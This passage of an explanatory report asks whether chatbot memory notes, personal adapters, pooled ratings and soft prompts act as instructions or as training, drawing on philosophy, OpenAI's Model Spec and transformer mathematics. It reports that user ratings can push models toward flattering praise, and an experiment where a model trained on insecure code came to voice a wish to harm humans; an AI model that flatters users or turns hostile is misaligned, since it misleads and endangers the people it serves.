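Li also tested questions that require some reasoning from the stored facts. When the search covered 100 facts or more, the Engram system beat retrieval, even when retrieval used a model two and a half times larger. But most of the extra facts were about other simulated people, and a chatbot's memory search would normally exclude those. The Engram system also had an adapter, shared by all users, that trained it to reason from personal facts. When Li gave retrieval the same adapter, retrieval was ahead at every size, though its lead shrank from ten points to three.

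No leading chatbot could simply adopt the method, because the lookup table has to be built into the model from pretraining onward. DeepSeek had released the code but no trained model, so Li trained four small models, the largest with 1.22 billion weights.

The writer's request for blunt criticism would be hard to store this way in any case. "The title of my novel is" makes a good trigger because only one answer follows it. The request has to take effect after any story, and every story ends in different words. The system could attach it to "what do you think?", but then it would also take effect when the writer asked about a restaurant. Rows suit facts that people ask for in predictable words, but a preference about how to reply needs a note or an adapter.

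### From a thumbs-down to the shared weights

Pressing thumbs-down takes far less effort than any of this, but the rating has a long way to travel before it changes a weight. The company can first use the rated conversations to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a score r. One simple way is to adjust the reward model until its scores match the share of users who approved:

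probability of a thumbs-up = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

Suppose users have rated 200 replies to story drafts. Of the 100 replies that open with praise, 70 got a thumbs-up and 30 a thumbs-down, so the best-fitting score is ln(70/30), or 0.85. Of the 100 that open with the story's problems, 60 got a thumbs-up and 40 a thumbs-down, so the score is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the writer then adds one thumbs-down to the first group, its score falls to ln(70/31), or 0.81, which is still well above the second group's.

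The scores then serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. For several replies to the same draft, the update makes each one more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the average:

θ′ = θ + η × (r − average r) × ∇ log P_θ(reply | context)

If half the replies open with praise and score 0.81, and the other half open with problems and score 0.41, the average is 0.61. The praising replies score 0.20 above the average and the blunt ones 0.20 below, so the update makes praise more likely. This also affects replies to the writer, because the same weights produce them. With 100 ratings of praising replies, it would take about 17 additional thumbs-downs to make the two styles score equally. With a million ratings, it would take about 167,000.

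The ratings also don't include reasons. The writer objects to the compliment, but the same reply may also have been long, full of bullet points and wrong about the plot. The reward model can single out the compliment only if many other ratings show the same pattern. Real systems are more complicated because they combine user ratings with other signals.

Some methods leave out the reward model and train directly on pairs of replies. Song and colleagues do this to personalize a model, treating text that the user wrote as the better reply and the model's generic answer as the worse one. For each reply, they compare its probability under the personalized model with its probability under the original:

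r(reply) = log P_personalized(reply) − log P_original(reply)

error = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that converted scores into probabilities above, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Before training, the two models give the same probabilities, so both scores are zero and the error is 0.69. If training makes the better reply twice as likely as before and the worse one half as likely, the difference between the scores rises to 1.39 and, with β at 1, the error falls to 0.22.

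In principle, a company could use this rule to train a personal adapter on the writer's reactions alone. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods of this kind in *PRIME*, pairing replies that had changed an author's mind with replies that had not. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters scored 26.3 and 24.5, compared with 26.6 for the model without personalization. The researchers had not expected this result and could not explain it.

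## What makes a lasting influence an instruction or a piece of training

Saved notes, personal adapters and pooled ratings all let something a user did in one conversation affect the replies in another. Let s stand for whatever carries the effect, which may be a sentence in a memory store, a small file of extra weights or a slight shift in the shared weights. Then s is a lasting influence on a behavior B, such as opening with criticism, if it changes how likely B is in later conversations:

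P(B in a new chat, with s) ≠ P(B in a new chat, without s)

Instructions and training can both meet this condition, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere.

In ordinary speech, an instruction is a message that tells its recipient what to do, from someone with some standing to direct them. The recipient can understand or misunderstand it, and the sender can take it back. Training is a process, usually of practice and correction, that changes what the trainee tends to do, and a piece of training is one such change. For example, a piano teacher may say "wrists up" at every lesson until the pupil keeps them up without being told. Each reminder was an instruction and the lasting posture is a piece of training, though nobody could name the week in which obeying became a habit.

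### Three accounts of the difference

According to the storage thesis, s is an instruction if it is in the context and training if it is in the weights. An engineer can therefore classify s by looking up where the product stores it. The thesis also fits the ordinary idea that instructions are made of words, although under some conditions a weight change can exactly reproduce the effect of a sentence.

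Under the three-property thesis, s is an instruction to the extent that it is inspectable, reversible and limited to the user's own conversations, and training to the extent that it is not. Because all three properties come in degrees, s can be partly an instruction and partly training. The thesis needs a further rule for cases where s has some of the properties but lacks others, such as a private profile that its owner can delete but not read.

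On the uptake account, whether s is an instruction or training depends on how it produces the behavior. If the chatbot does B because it judges that someone has asked for B, and it is disposed to do what that person asks, then s is an instruction. If s has changed the chatbot's dispositions so that B no longer depends on anyone having asked for it, s is training. The piano pupil has likewise been trained once the pupil's wrists stay up even when no one else is in the room.

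### Wanting one thing because of another

A distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel makes the uptake account more precise. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel separates unmotivated desires, which just come over a person, from motivated ones, which a person has for a reason. Hunger is unmotivated. Lack of food causes it, but nobody becomes hungry by thinking about the lack of food. If a hungry person finds the refrigerator empty and wants to go shopping, that desire is motivated by hunger. If they then find a casserole in the freezer, they no longer want to shop, though they are still hungry.

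A chatbot that follows the writer's note has something like the shopper's desire. It is disposed to do what users ask, and it criticizes first because the note records that this user asked for that. A trained habit of criticizing first is more like hunger. The training explains why the chatbot has the habit, but the chatbot does not criticize in order to do what anyone asked.

This suggests a test: remove the reason for the behavior and see whether the behavior stops. The writer might tell the chatbot that the note about criticism came from someone else who had used the account. A chatbot that was complying with the note would no longer have a reason to withhold praise, while a trained habit would continue. Typing "please be warm about this one" would not work as a test, because even a chatbot with a trained habit might follow a new request, just as a person who habitually interrupts can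 keep quiet for an evening when asked.

Nagel thought that a motivated desire can arise without an earlier desire behind it. On his view, people can want to provide for a future need simply because they recognize that need as a reason. Likewise, a chatbot might open with criticism because it has concluded from the writer's past revisions that criticism helps. The writer would then have no request to withdraw, but might stop the behavior by showing that the criticism had done no good. The uptake account therefore has to allow for a chatbot's own judgment as well as for instructions and habits.

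According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and OpenAI does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in an order of authority. In Nagel's terms, OpenAI wants its models' particular aims to be motivated by what people have asked them to do.

### Whether a chatbot wants anything

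All this assumes that a chatbot's dispositions are stable enough for us to say that it wants things. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat that as an open question. They think language models probably have internal representations of the world, but they are much less sure about desires. On one view they consider, interpretationism, a system has desires if its behavior is complex enough to be best explained by goals and beliefs. Coding agents seem to qualify, since they make plans, carry them out over many steps and revise them when tests fail.

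Goldstein and Levinstein object that an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, which makes any desires one attributes to it "parasitic on explicit instructions" and so counts against their being real desires. This is no problem for the uptake account, which requires a desire that exists only because someone gave an instruction. They also object that agents start each session with no memory of the last one. That is no longer true of a chatbot with a memory feature, though the model's weights still retain nothing between sessions.

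Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behavior, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so the agent that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote on Monday. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behavior.

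The choice between these replies affects how to classify the writer's note. If a stable goal of pleasing the user persists across sessions, the note is an instruction to an existing agent about how to please this particular user. If each session produces a new agent, the note helps make that agent what it is. This makes it more like an upbringing than an order, although it is still text that the writer can delete.

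The uptake account can be used even if neither reply is right. It can drop the word "want" and consider only how the chatbot's behavior varies. The behavior depends on the request if the chatbot is likely to criticize first when its information indicates that the writer still wants this, and unlikely to when the information indicates otherwise. The behavior doesn't depend on the request if the chatbot is about equally likely to criticize first in both cases.

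### The same replies, asked for and not asked for

Experiments on training give some evidence that the uptake account marks a real difference. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a chatbot as a character, the Assistant, whose lines the language model writes. Training the model to give reply y to prompt x makes the Assistant more like a character who would answer x with y. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this picture is, but it explains several odd results.

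In one line of experiments, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then began to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This broad change did not occur when researchers trained on the same code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Training changed the weights in both versions, but writing insecure code counted as doing what the user had asked only in the second.

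Something similar might happen with blunt criticism, though the experiments did not cover it. Suppose a developer trains an adapter on harsh replies to stories, using prompts that never ask for harshness. The account that Marks and colleagues propose suggests that the model would take on a character who is harsh without being asked, and who may well be harsh about a eulogy too. If every training prompt asked for harshness, the adapter would mostly learn to comply with that request, but the writer would then have to keep making it, perhaps through a saved note.

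How a model takes up an influence does not always match where the influence is stored, either. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues also discuss, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. It applied a description stored in its weights. An adapter could hold "this user wants criticism with no praise first" in the same way. If the chatbot then opened with criticism because the user wanted that, the adapter would be carrying an instruction under the uptake account. Dennis and colleagues did not examine why their model answered as it did, so their tests cannot show whether their adapters worked this way.

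Text in the context can also shape a model's behavior without the model treating it as a request. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a model that had only been pretrained into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations in its context. The samples showed an assistant being helpful, and the model continued the pattern. The storage thesis classes those conversations as instruction. On the uptake account, they are not clearly instruction, because the model was imitating rather than complying. They are not training in the usual sense either, because the weights stayed the same. The uptake account was meant to sort every lasting influence into instruction or training, but it leaves some out.

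### The argument for the three properties

The three-property thesis sets these questions about motives aside. The argument for it has three steps:

1. The distinction between instruction and training matters because it settles who can see an influence, who can undo it and whom it affects.
2. Those matters depend on inspectability, reversibility and per-user scope, and not on whether text or weights carry the influence.
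3. A classification should follow whatever makes it matter.

Whether something counts as an instruction should therefore depend on the three properties, not on where it is stored. This view is attractive for the writer, who wants to know why the chatbot is suddenly so hard on a story, how to make it stop, and whether a friend who uses the same product will get the same treatment. Learning that the cause is a LoRA adapter answers none of these questions.

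People who worry about chatbot memory tend to ask about these properties too. In *When AI remembers everything*, an article on IBM's website, Brodsky raises the question of per-user scope by asking whether a person's memory can stay separate from the model or might influence its behavior more broadly. Payel Das, an IBM researcher, tells Brodsky that some designs organize memory into readable, editable pieces and others are more implicit. Das also warns that too much visibility may overwhelm users, so even a fully inspectable memory might give them less control in practice than it seems to.

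The claim that the properties do not depend on storage is partly empirical. Notes are usually easier to read than weights, and most weights that users affect today are shared by all users. But developers could build a text profile that users never see, or a private adapter that comes with a list of the facts it stores and a delete button.

It is less clear why the distinction matters. In the eulogy case from the start of the report, it mattered partly because it affected who was responsible. Control affects responsibility, because someone who could easily have removed an influence but chose to leave it is partly to blame for what it does. But responsibility also depends on whether the person asked for the influence. Suppose the developer, without being asked, built an adapter from a few irritated remarks, and the writer can read and delete it. The writer controls the adapter but never asked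 for what it does. If the writer had instead dictated a note to the same effect, they would have the same control but more of the responsibility.

The idea that a classification should follow what makes it matter is also open to question. Patients care how long an infection will last, what will cure it and who else might catch it. Doctors classify infections by the organism that causes them because knowing the organism helps to predict all of those things, as well as what the infection will do next. Similarly, if the uptake account is a better guide to how a chatbot will treat a eulogy, then even people who care only about results may have reason to classify influences by how they work.

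### Secret orders and easily dropped habits

A more basic objection is that the three properties describe how much control people have over an influence, not what kind of influence it is. For example, keeping an order secret doesn't stop it from being an order, and a habit that someone can drop in a day is still a habit until they drop it.

The thesis would seem to classify a chatbot's hidden instructions as training, though developers would not call them that. Users typically cannot read or remove these instructions, and one set may serve everyone who uses an app, so from the user's side they lack all three properties. Yet when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's hidden instructions to reduce its flattery, it was changing what the model had been told to do.

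A defender can answer that control is relative to a person. The developer can read and delete the hidden text, so it is an instruction for the developer, though for the user it might as well be training. This preserves the thesis, but it means that the same sentence is an instruction for one person and training for another.

Users can also lose track of their own rules. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an AI research tool that Illingworth had told to collect only peer-reviewed work. The field then moved toward preprints and reports from AI companies, and for months the tool left out papers that colleagues kept emailing. Nothing looked like an error, because the only symptom was missing papers. Illingworth eventually found the rule near the top of the tool's memory file. It had been readable all along, but during those months Illingworth had no more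 practical control over it than over a habit. It was still an instruction, and the problem arose because the tool kept following it.

The private adapter is the reverse case, a habit that its owner could end at once by deleting the file. But while the file was in use, the chatbot might criticize a eulogy harshly without treating harshness as something anyone had asked for, and the owner's ability to delete the file would not change this.

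The best reply to the objection is that practical classifications often rightly depend on how people can control a thing. In English property law, whether a bookcase passes to the buyer with the house depends on how firmly it is attached and for what purpose, and a court can decide this without defining furniture. People who write privacy rules or design settings pages also classify things for a practical purpose. For them, a private adapter and a private note may belong together if users can inspect, delete and confine both.

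But the reply is a better reason for grouping deletable adapters with instructions than for calling them instructions. If a company told the writer that a deletable adapter was "just an instruction", the writer would reasonably expect the chatbot to notice when the instruction no longer applied. A chatbot with the adapter might never notice. Calling the adapter a private, removable influence would describe the writer's control over it without implying anything else.

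### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a well-known argument about storage in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. Inga has an ordinary memory. Both hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decide to go. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

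Clark and Chalmers think a notebook must meet certain conditions to serve as memory. Otto always has his with him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he finds, as Inga trusts her memory. Otto also consciously endorsed the information when he wrote it down, but Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary.

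ChatGPT's original list of saved memories meets the condition of ready access well, because the software put the whole list into every conversation. A search over old chats meets it less well, because the model may not run the search. It is more doubtful that models automatically endorse what they remember. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI now wants its models to weigh the usefulness of remembered information against the risk that it is out of date or they have misread it. A model that did this would treat its notes more as Inga treats a tip from a friend than as Otto treats his notebook.

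The answer also depends on whether Otto corresponds to the model or to the whole product, which includes the memory store. The note reaches the model from outside as text, but the product as a whole already had it. If Clark and Chalmers are right that a lasting state of a system can be in a notebook, then the fact that a note reaches the model as text does not show that it is merely something the system has been told. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa deny that a close connection to a mind makes a notebook part of it, and if they are right, this objection to the storage thesis fails.

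Otto's notebook also counts against the three-property thesis. He can read it, tear out a page and keep it to himself, but those properties don't make the museum's address an instruction.

Otto's notebook supplies a belief, and he acts on it because he wants to see the exhibition. The writer's note works similarly. "User wants criticism of drafts with no praise first" is a statement about the user, and it leads to criticism only if the chatbot is already disposed to give users what they want. On the uptake account, the note is an instruction because it combines a stored fact with this general disposition to comply. If the same store contained "I am a harsh critic" and the chatbot simply acted the part, the entry would be much closer to a trait, although it would be just as easy to delete.

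### How OpenAI ranks requests and remembered preferences

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, distinguishes some stored text from other stored text. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), already separated root-level rules from defaults that users or developers could override. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), in the version of October 29, 2026, OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what both allow. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order fundamentally unchanged. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

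Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes memories as contextual evidence that a model should use to understand what people intend and prefer. According to KIberblick, a preference that the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So if a background process has inferred that a user dislikes praise, but the user types "please be warm about this one", the model should be warm. It should also be warm if the developer of a homework app has told it to encourage students.

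OpenAI also wants its models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and not to treat a request made for one occasion as a lasting preference. A model can do this only if the record includes that information. An entry like "User wants criticism of drafts with no praise first" may not show whether the user said this or the model inferred it, or whether it was meant for only one draft.

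A chatbot should be even more careful with facts that nobody told it. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and the model finds an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should not ignore the email, but it should ask the user before passing the information to another restaurant in a note on the new order. Likewise, a user who said "I'm a committed Democrat" in an earlier chat has not asked for slanted news. Infobae reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one.

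All these items would be instructions under the storage thesis. OpenAI treats some as instructions and others as evidence, depending on whether a person has asked for something, which is much closer to the uptake account.

The same concern for what a person meant applies to standing requests. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate lava cake, ChatGPT should ask about it, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for a child's class, ChatGPT should not ask, because the standing request was never meant to cover those. Similarly, a model that understood why the writer wanted blunt criticism of stories would have reason not to criticize a eulogy that way.

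thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more tightly, so that a later craving could not so easily undo an earlier rule. That would make a standing instruction harder to reverse without turning it into training. It is a small but clear case in which control and kind come apart, and here the user would be choosing to have less control.

OpenAI's own rules are harder to place. thezvi notes that the Model Spec is the only source of root-level instructions, yet Newsroom America reports that OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets. To the extent that this training works, the company's most authoritative instructions are in the weights. Anyone can read them, but users cannot remove them and they affect everybody. Under both the storage thesis and the three-property thesis, they would therefore be mainly training. Under the uptake account, they could still be instructions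 if the model applies them as rules from OpenAI and has not merely picked up the habits they describe. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives some support for the view that the company is aiming for this, since it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly cover a situation, though OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

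### Two settings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's settings separate memory from training more crudely. The Decoder reports that users can turn saved memories and references to past chats on or off separately, under "Personalization". Training has its own setting, "Improve the model for everyone". The writer can therefore save a note about criticism and keep unrated chats out of training, or allow training and save no notes.

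These controls are divided by where the information goes, either into the user's own later chats or into a model that everyone uses. In current products, the storage thesis and per-user scope would both produce nearly the same division, so the settings are poor evidence for preferring one to the other. A personal adapter would separate the two, because it would change weights, as training does, but for only one person, as memory does. OpenAI would be classifying the adapter by scope if it put the switch for it under "Personalization", and by storage if it put the switch with model training.

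### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

European regulators have had to decide the related question of when a company that changes someone else's model becomes responsible for it. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has duties such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. According to guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

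If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The adapters that Dennis and colleagues trained took an hour and a half on a data-center chip. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a generous figure, that comes to

5,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is about 6,000 times higher. A company that trained one such adapter for each of a million users would use 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, well above the threshold, but it is not obvious whether a regulator should count that as one modification or a million.

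The rule depends on both where a change is stored and how large it is. Adding text to the context takes no training computation, so under this test a hidden instruction or a saved note could never make its author the provider of the model, however much it changed the replies. The company might still have separate duties as the provider of an AI system built on that model. Only very large changes to the weights can count, whether or not users can see or reverse them. An engineer would call the writer's overnight adapter training, but the original developer would still be the model's only provider.

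## Whether the place of storage marks the difference

Suppose a developer moves the writer's preference for criticism without praise from a saved note into an adapter. Under the storage thesis, this turns an instruction into training, even if the replies stay the same. That makes sense only if context and weights are really different places to store an influence. Some recent mathematics seems to show that they are not, because for any piece of context, some change to the weights would have had exactly the same effect on the model's next token.

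### A context rewritten as a change in the weights

Nearly all chatbots use transformers, which are models built as a stack of similar blocks. The two main parts of each block are an attention layer and a small network. The attention layer combines the list of numbers for the current token with the lists for earlier tokens, which is how a saved note affects the reply. The network then processes the current token's list by itself, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let z be the list that reaches W when the note is absent, and z_C the list when the note is in the context. The multiplication gives Wz without the note and Wz_C with it.

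Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change to W can make up the whole difference:

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Here zᵀ is z written as a row, and ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of z's entries. Multiplying ΔW by z gives W(z_C − z), because zᵀz equals ‖z‖² and the two cancel. Adding this to Wz gives Wz_C. The patched network therefore starts, without the note, from exactly the numbers the note would have produced.

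Lists of two numbers are enough for an example:

W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], z = (1, 0), z_C = (1, 1)

The note changes the second number in the list from 0 to 1. With the note, the network starts from Wz_C = (2 + 1, 0 + 3) = (3, 3), and without it, from Wz = (2, 0). The patch depends on the difference z_C − z = (0, 1), which W turns into (1, 3). The formula gives ΔW = [[1, 0], [3, 0]], so the patched matrix is [[3, 1], [3, 3]]. Multiplying this matrix by the original z = (1, 0) also gives (3, 3).

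Real blocks are more complicated, partly because each one also adds its input to its output, so some of the note's effect bypasses W. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) gives the extra changes needed for Gemma, Llama and most other current designs. It also extends the proof to whole models. The patch to the first block makes its output correct, so the next block receives the right input and the same argument applies to it.

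The researchers tried this on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, with a prompt for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast by a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model produced the same tokens without the prompt as the original model did with it. With less precise 16-bit numbers, which are common in practice, the two models' outputs matched on 87.5% of tokens at first, and on all of them once the researchers used a more stable version of the patch.

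But this equivalence may not hold for the next token. Suppose the list for that token is (0, 1). The original matrix turns it into (1, 3), and so does the patched one, because ΔW times (0, 1) is (0, 0). Dherin and colleagues proved that the patch has no effect on any list at right angles to z. The note could still have affected this token. If it would have moved the list from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the network should start from (3, 3), but the old patch leaves it at (1, 3).

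Each token therefore needs its own patch, and Goldwaser and colleagues computed a new set of patches for every token of the Mars forecast. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025), which extended the original theorem independently, also found that different positions in a text need different updates. Computing a patch requires first running the model with the full prompt to find out what the patch has to reproduce, so someone still has to keep the prompt as text.

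A patch of this kind is not a lasting disposition. Dherin and colleagues call the changes implicit because a computer running the model never makes them. When the writer closes the chat, W is unchanged, and only the note could affect the next chat.

Dherin and colleagues also showed that, as a context grows, the successive patches can be written as gradient descent, the rule that developers use for training. As they point out, any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way if one chooses a suitable error, so the form alone is little evidence that a model trains itself whenever it processes a prompt. Their better evidence comes from a small transformer that solved simple prediction problems from examples. The implicit patches and real fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions, but only the fine-tuning altered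 the model for the next problem.

### Patches that last

A single patch can sometimes serve more than one token. In the example, adding the patch for (0, 1) to the one for (1, 0) turns W into [[3, 3], [3, 3]], which gives the right answer, (3, 3), for both. Suppose a third token has the list (1, 1), and the note would move it to (1, 2). The network should start from (4, 6), but the new matrix gives (6, 6). No matrix can get all three right, because its output for (1, 1) is always the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real lists have thousands of entries, so one patch can serve more tokens, but a model also processes far more than thousands of different lists.

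Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore looked for the best compromise. They ran a model on examples with and without an instruction, compared the lists, and calculated the change to each matrix that would minimize the total squared error. They added a scaled version of this change to the weights, then repeated the procedure with more batches of examples. For the three tokens above, the compromise is [[2.33, 2.33], [3, 3]]. Its results are close but not exact, with (2.33, 3) twice instead of (3, 3), and (4.67, 6) instead of (4, 6).

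This patch does last, and the model needs nothing in its context to act on it. Mazzawi and colleagues compared patched and prompted versions of Gemma 3 with a billion weights:

| Task | Instruction in context | Lasting patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
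| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

They also had the model rewrite abusive comments politely. Of the rewrites, 6.7% were still toxic with the instruction and 6.2% with the patch, although the patched model kept somewhat less of the original meaning. The patches did worst on the invented facts, where accuracy dropped considerably when questions were worded differently from the examples used to make the patch.

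The writer's request is more like polite rewriting than a list of facts, since it tells the model how to treat whatever text arrives. A lasting patch might capture the request quite well, but not exactly, and the exact patches last for only one token. The theorems therefore do not refute the storage thesis. Making a patch last also takes something close to ordinary training, since Mazzawi and colleagues had to correct the weights step by step.

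### Soft prompts

The storage thesis is harder to apply to a soft prompt, which seems to be in both places. A soft prompt consists of lists of numbers like those that represent tokens, except that training finds them directly, and they need not correspond to any words. The software places them before the lists for the user's message. The model's own weights do not change.

Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) built a memory of this kind in *Latent Personal Memory*. Each user has a private store of about 65,000 numbers, trained to help the model predict the next part of that user's history. When the user asks a question, a network that all users share combines it with the store and produces a few soft-prompt lists suited to that question. The writer's store would therefore affect an answer about a story differently from an answer about a tax form.

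If the place of storage decided how an influence works, one might expect a soft prompt to act like text. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the results for an 8-billion-weight model were quite different:

| What the model had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation as text | 71.1% |
| Passages found by retrieval | 51.4% |
| Latent Personal Memory | 33.3% |
| LoRA adapter | 33.1% |
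| Ordinary soft prompt | 31.9% |

Both kinds of soft prompt entered the model at the same point as text and performed like an adapter. Compression must explain some of this performance, since a few lists of numbers cannot hold every detail of a conversation, wherever they enter the model. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about users whose preferences change, the system came much closer to the score with the full history, 48.2% against 53.3%. It did well on questions about why users had changed their minds and badly on plain facts, roughly as one would expect from a summary made by training.

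A defender of the storage thesis has to decide what "context" means. A soft prompt counts as training if context means only text, but as an instruction if context means whatever enters the model along with the user's message. In the second case, nobody wrote the instruction, and it may not translate into any sentence.

### Training a model to act as if the note were there

Context distillation trains the effect of an instruction into a model's weights. A developer runs the model with a prompt and records the probabilities of its replies, then trains a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt. Askell and colleagues described this method in 2021, in the paper that also presented their assistant made from fourteen sample conversations.

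Suppose that with the note in its context the model opens with criticism 90% of the time and with praise 10% of the time, while the copy, which has no note, starts at 20% and 80%. The usual measure of the mismatch is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.15

If training brings the copy to 85% and 15%, the mismatch falls to 0.01. The developer repeats this over many drafts, and the choice of drafts affects what the copy learns. A capable model given the note and a eulogy might treat the note as not meant for eulogies and reply gently. If the practice set contains eulogies, the copy learns to reply gently to them too.

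Weights have more than enough room for this. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, proved a lower limit on the mismatch between a context and any fixed replacement for it:

total mismatch ≥ information the replies reveal about the context − information the replacement stores about it

Suppose the writer's preference could be any of eight equally likely styles, and the replies reveal which. That is 3 bits of information, so a replacement that stored only 1 bit would have a total error of at least 2 bits across all the replies. A rank-16 adapter for a single matrix has 131,072 weights, which at 16 bits each can hold about 2.1 million bits, far more than a one-sentence note needs. Lack of space would therefore not prevent a good copy, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one.

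The three accounts classify these cases differently:

| Case | Storage thesis | Three-property thesis | Uptake account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch recomputed for each token | Instruction, because only the note lasts | Same as the note | Same as the note |
| Lasting patch for one user | Training | Mostly instruction if the user can remove it | Training, unless the model acts as if someone had asked |
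| Personal soft prompt | Depends on what "context" means | Mostly instruction, though hard to read | Probably training, because it contains no request |
| Note distilled into a personal adapter | Training | Mostly instruction if the user can remove it | Depends on whether the behavior would stop if the user withdrew the request |

The soft prompt fits the three-property thesis less neatly than the table suggests, because the network that turns each store into a soft prompt was trained on all users' histories. Other people's histories therefore partly shape each user's replies.

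The distilled note is an especially hard case. A developer could include practice chats in which the writer says the note came from someone else who had used the account. The model with the note would go back to praising, and the copy would learn to do the same. The copy's behavior would then depend on whether the writer still wanted criticism, even though the original request was no longer in its context. Under the uptake account, that would be an instruction stored in weights. Without such chats, the copy might keep criticizing, and under the uptake account the result would be training.

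Under the storage thesis, every distilled note counts as training, which avoids this difficulty. But two systems then fall into different categories even if they give almost the same replies in every situation anyone has tried. To justify this, a defender of the thesis needs evidence that the systems would reply differently in other situations.

### The same facts in two places

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in two ways. In one condition, they put the training documents in the context. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the documents and left them out of the context. They used invented people and nonsense words so that the model could not already know the answers.

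One set of documents described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the right name out of four. The model got nearly every question right with the documents in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning on them.

That contrast is partly an effect of the test, so it is not clear evidence of a difference in kind. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time, and the model did about that well before fine-tuning. It did worse afterward because it preferred names that had appeared after descriptions in the training documents, and those names were always wrong in the test. It had learned a pattern about where names come in a sentence, and this overrode anything it had learned about the people.

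Putting the documents in the context also worked better than training on them in other tests, but the gap was smaller. In one, the model learned a hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose the correct reversal. The most realistic dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects under made-up names, with facts that supported one another. Here fine-tuning alone was enough for some of the reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. The context was still better on average, though both methods did poorly on categories that had only one fact in the documents.

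Lampinen and colleagues then reduced the gap by expanding the training set. They had a model rephrase the documents, reverse the statements and work out what followed from them, and added the results. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the documents in context on the celebrity test, and did better in many of the tests on made-up categories. A difference that a developer can remove by adding training data is hard to regard as a difference in kind.

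A defender might answer that the added material came from a model with the original documents in its context, so the flexible reasoning happened there and training only stored its conclusions. With the writer's note in context, a model could infer that someone who dislikes praise before criticism probably doesn't want an encouraging preamble to a chapter outline either. An adapter might handle that case only if someone had thought of outlines in advance. This is a serious point, but it is weaker if models can draw new conclusions from what training has stored, and the model that learned to answer in German as Pangolin from descriptions alone did something close to that.

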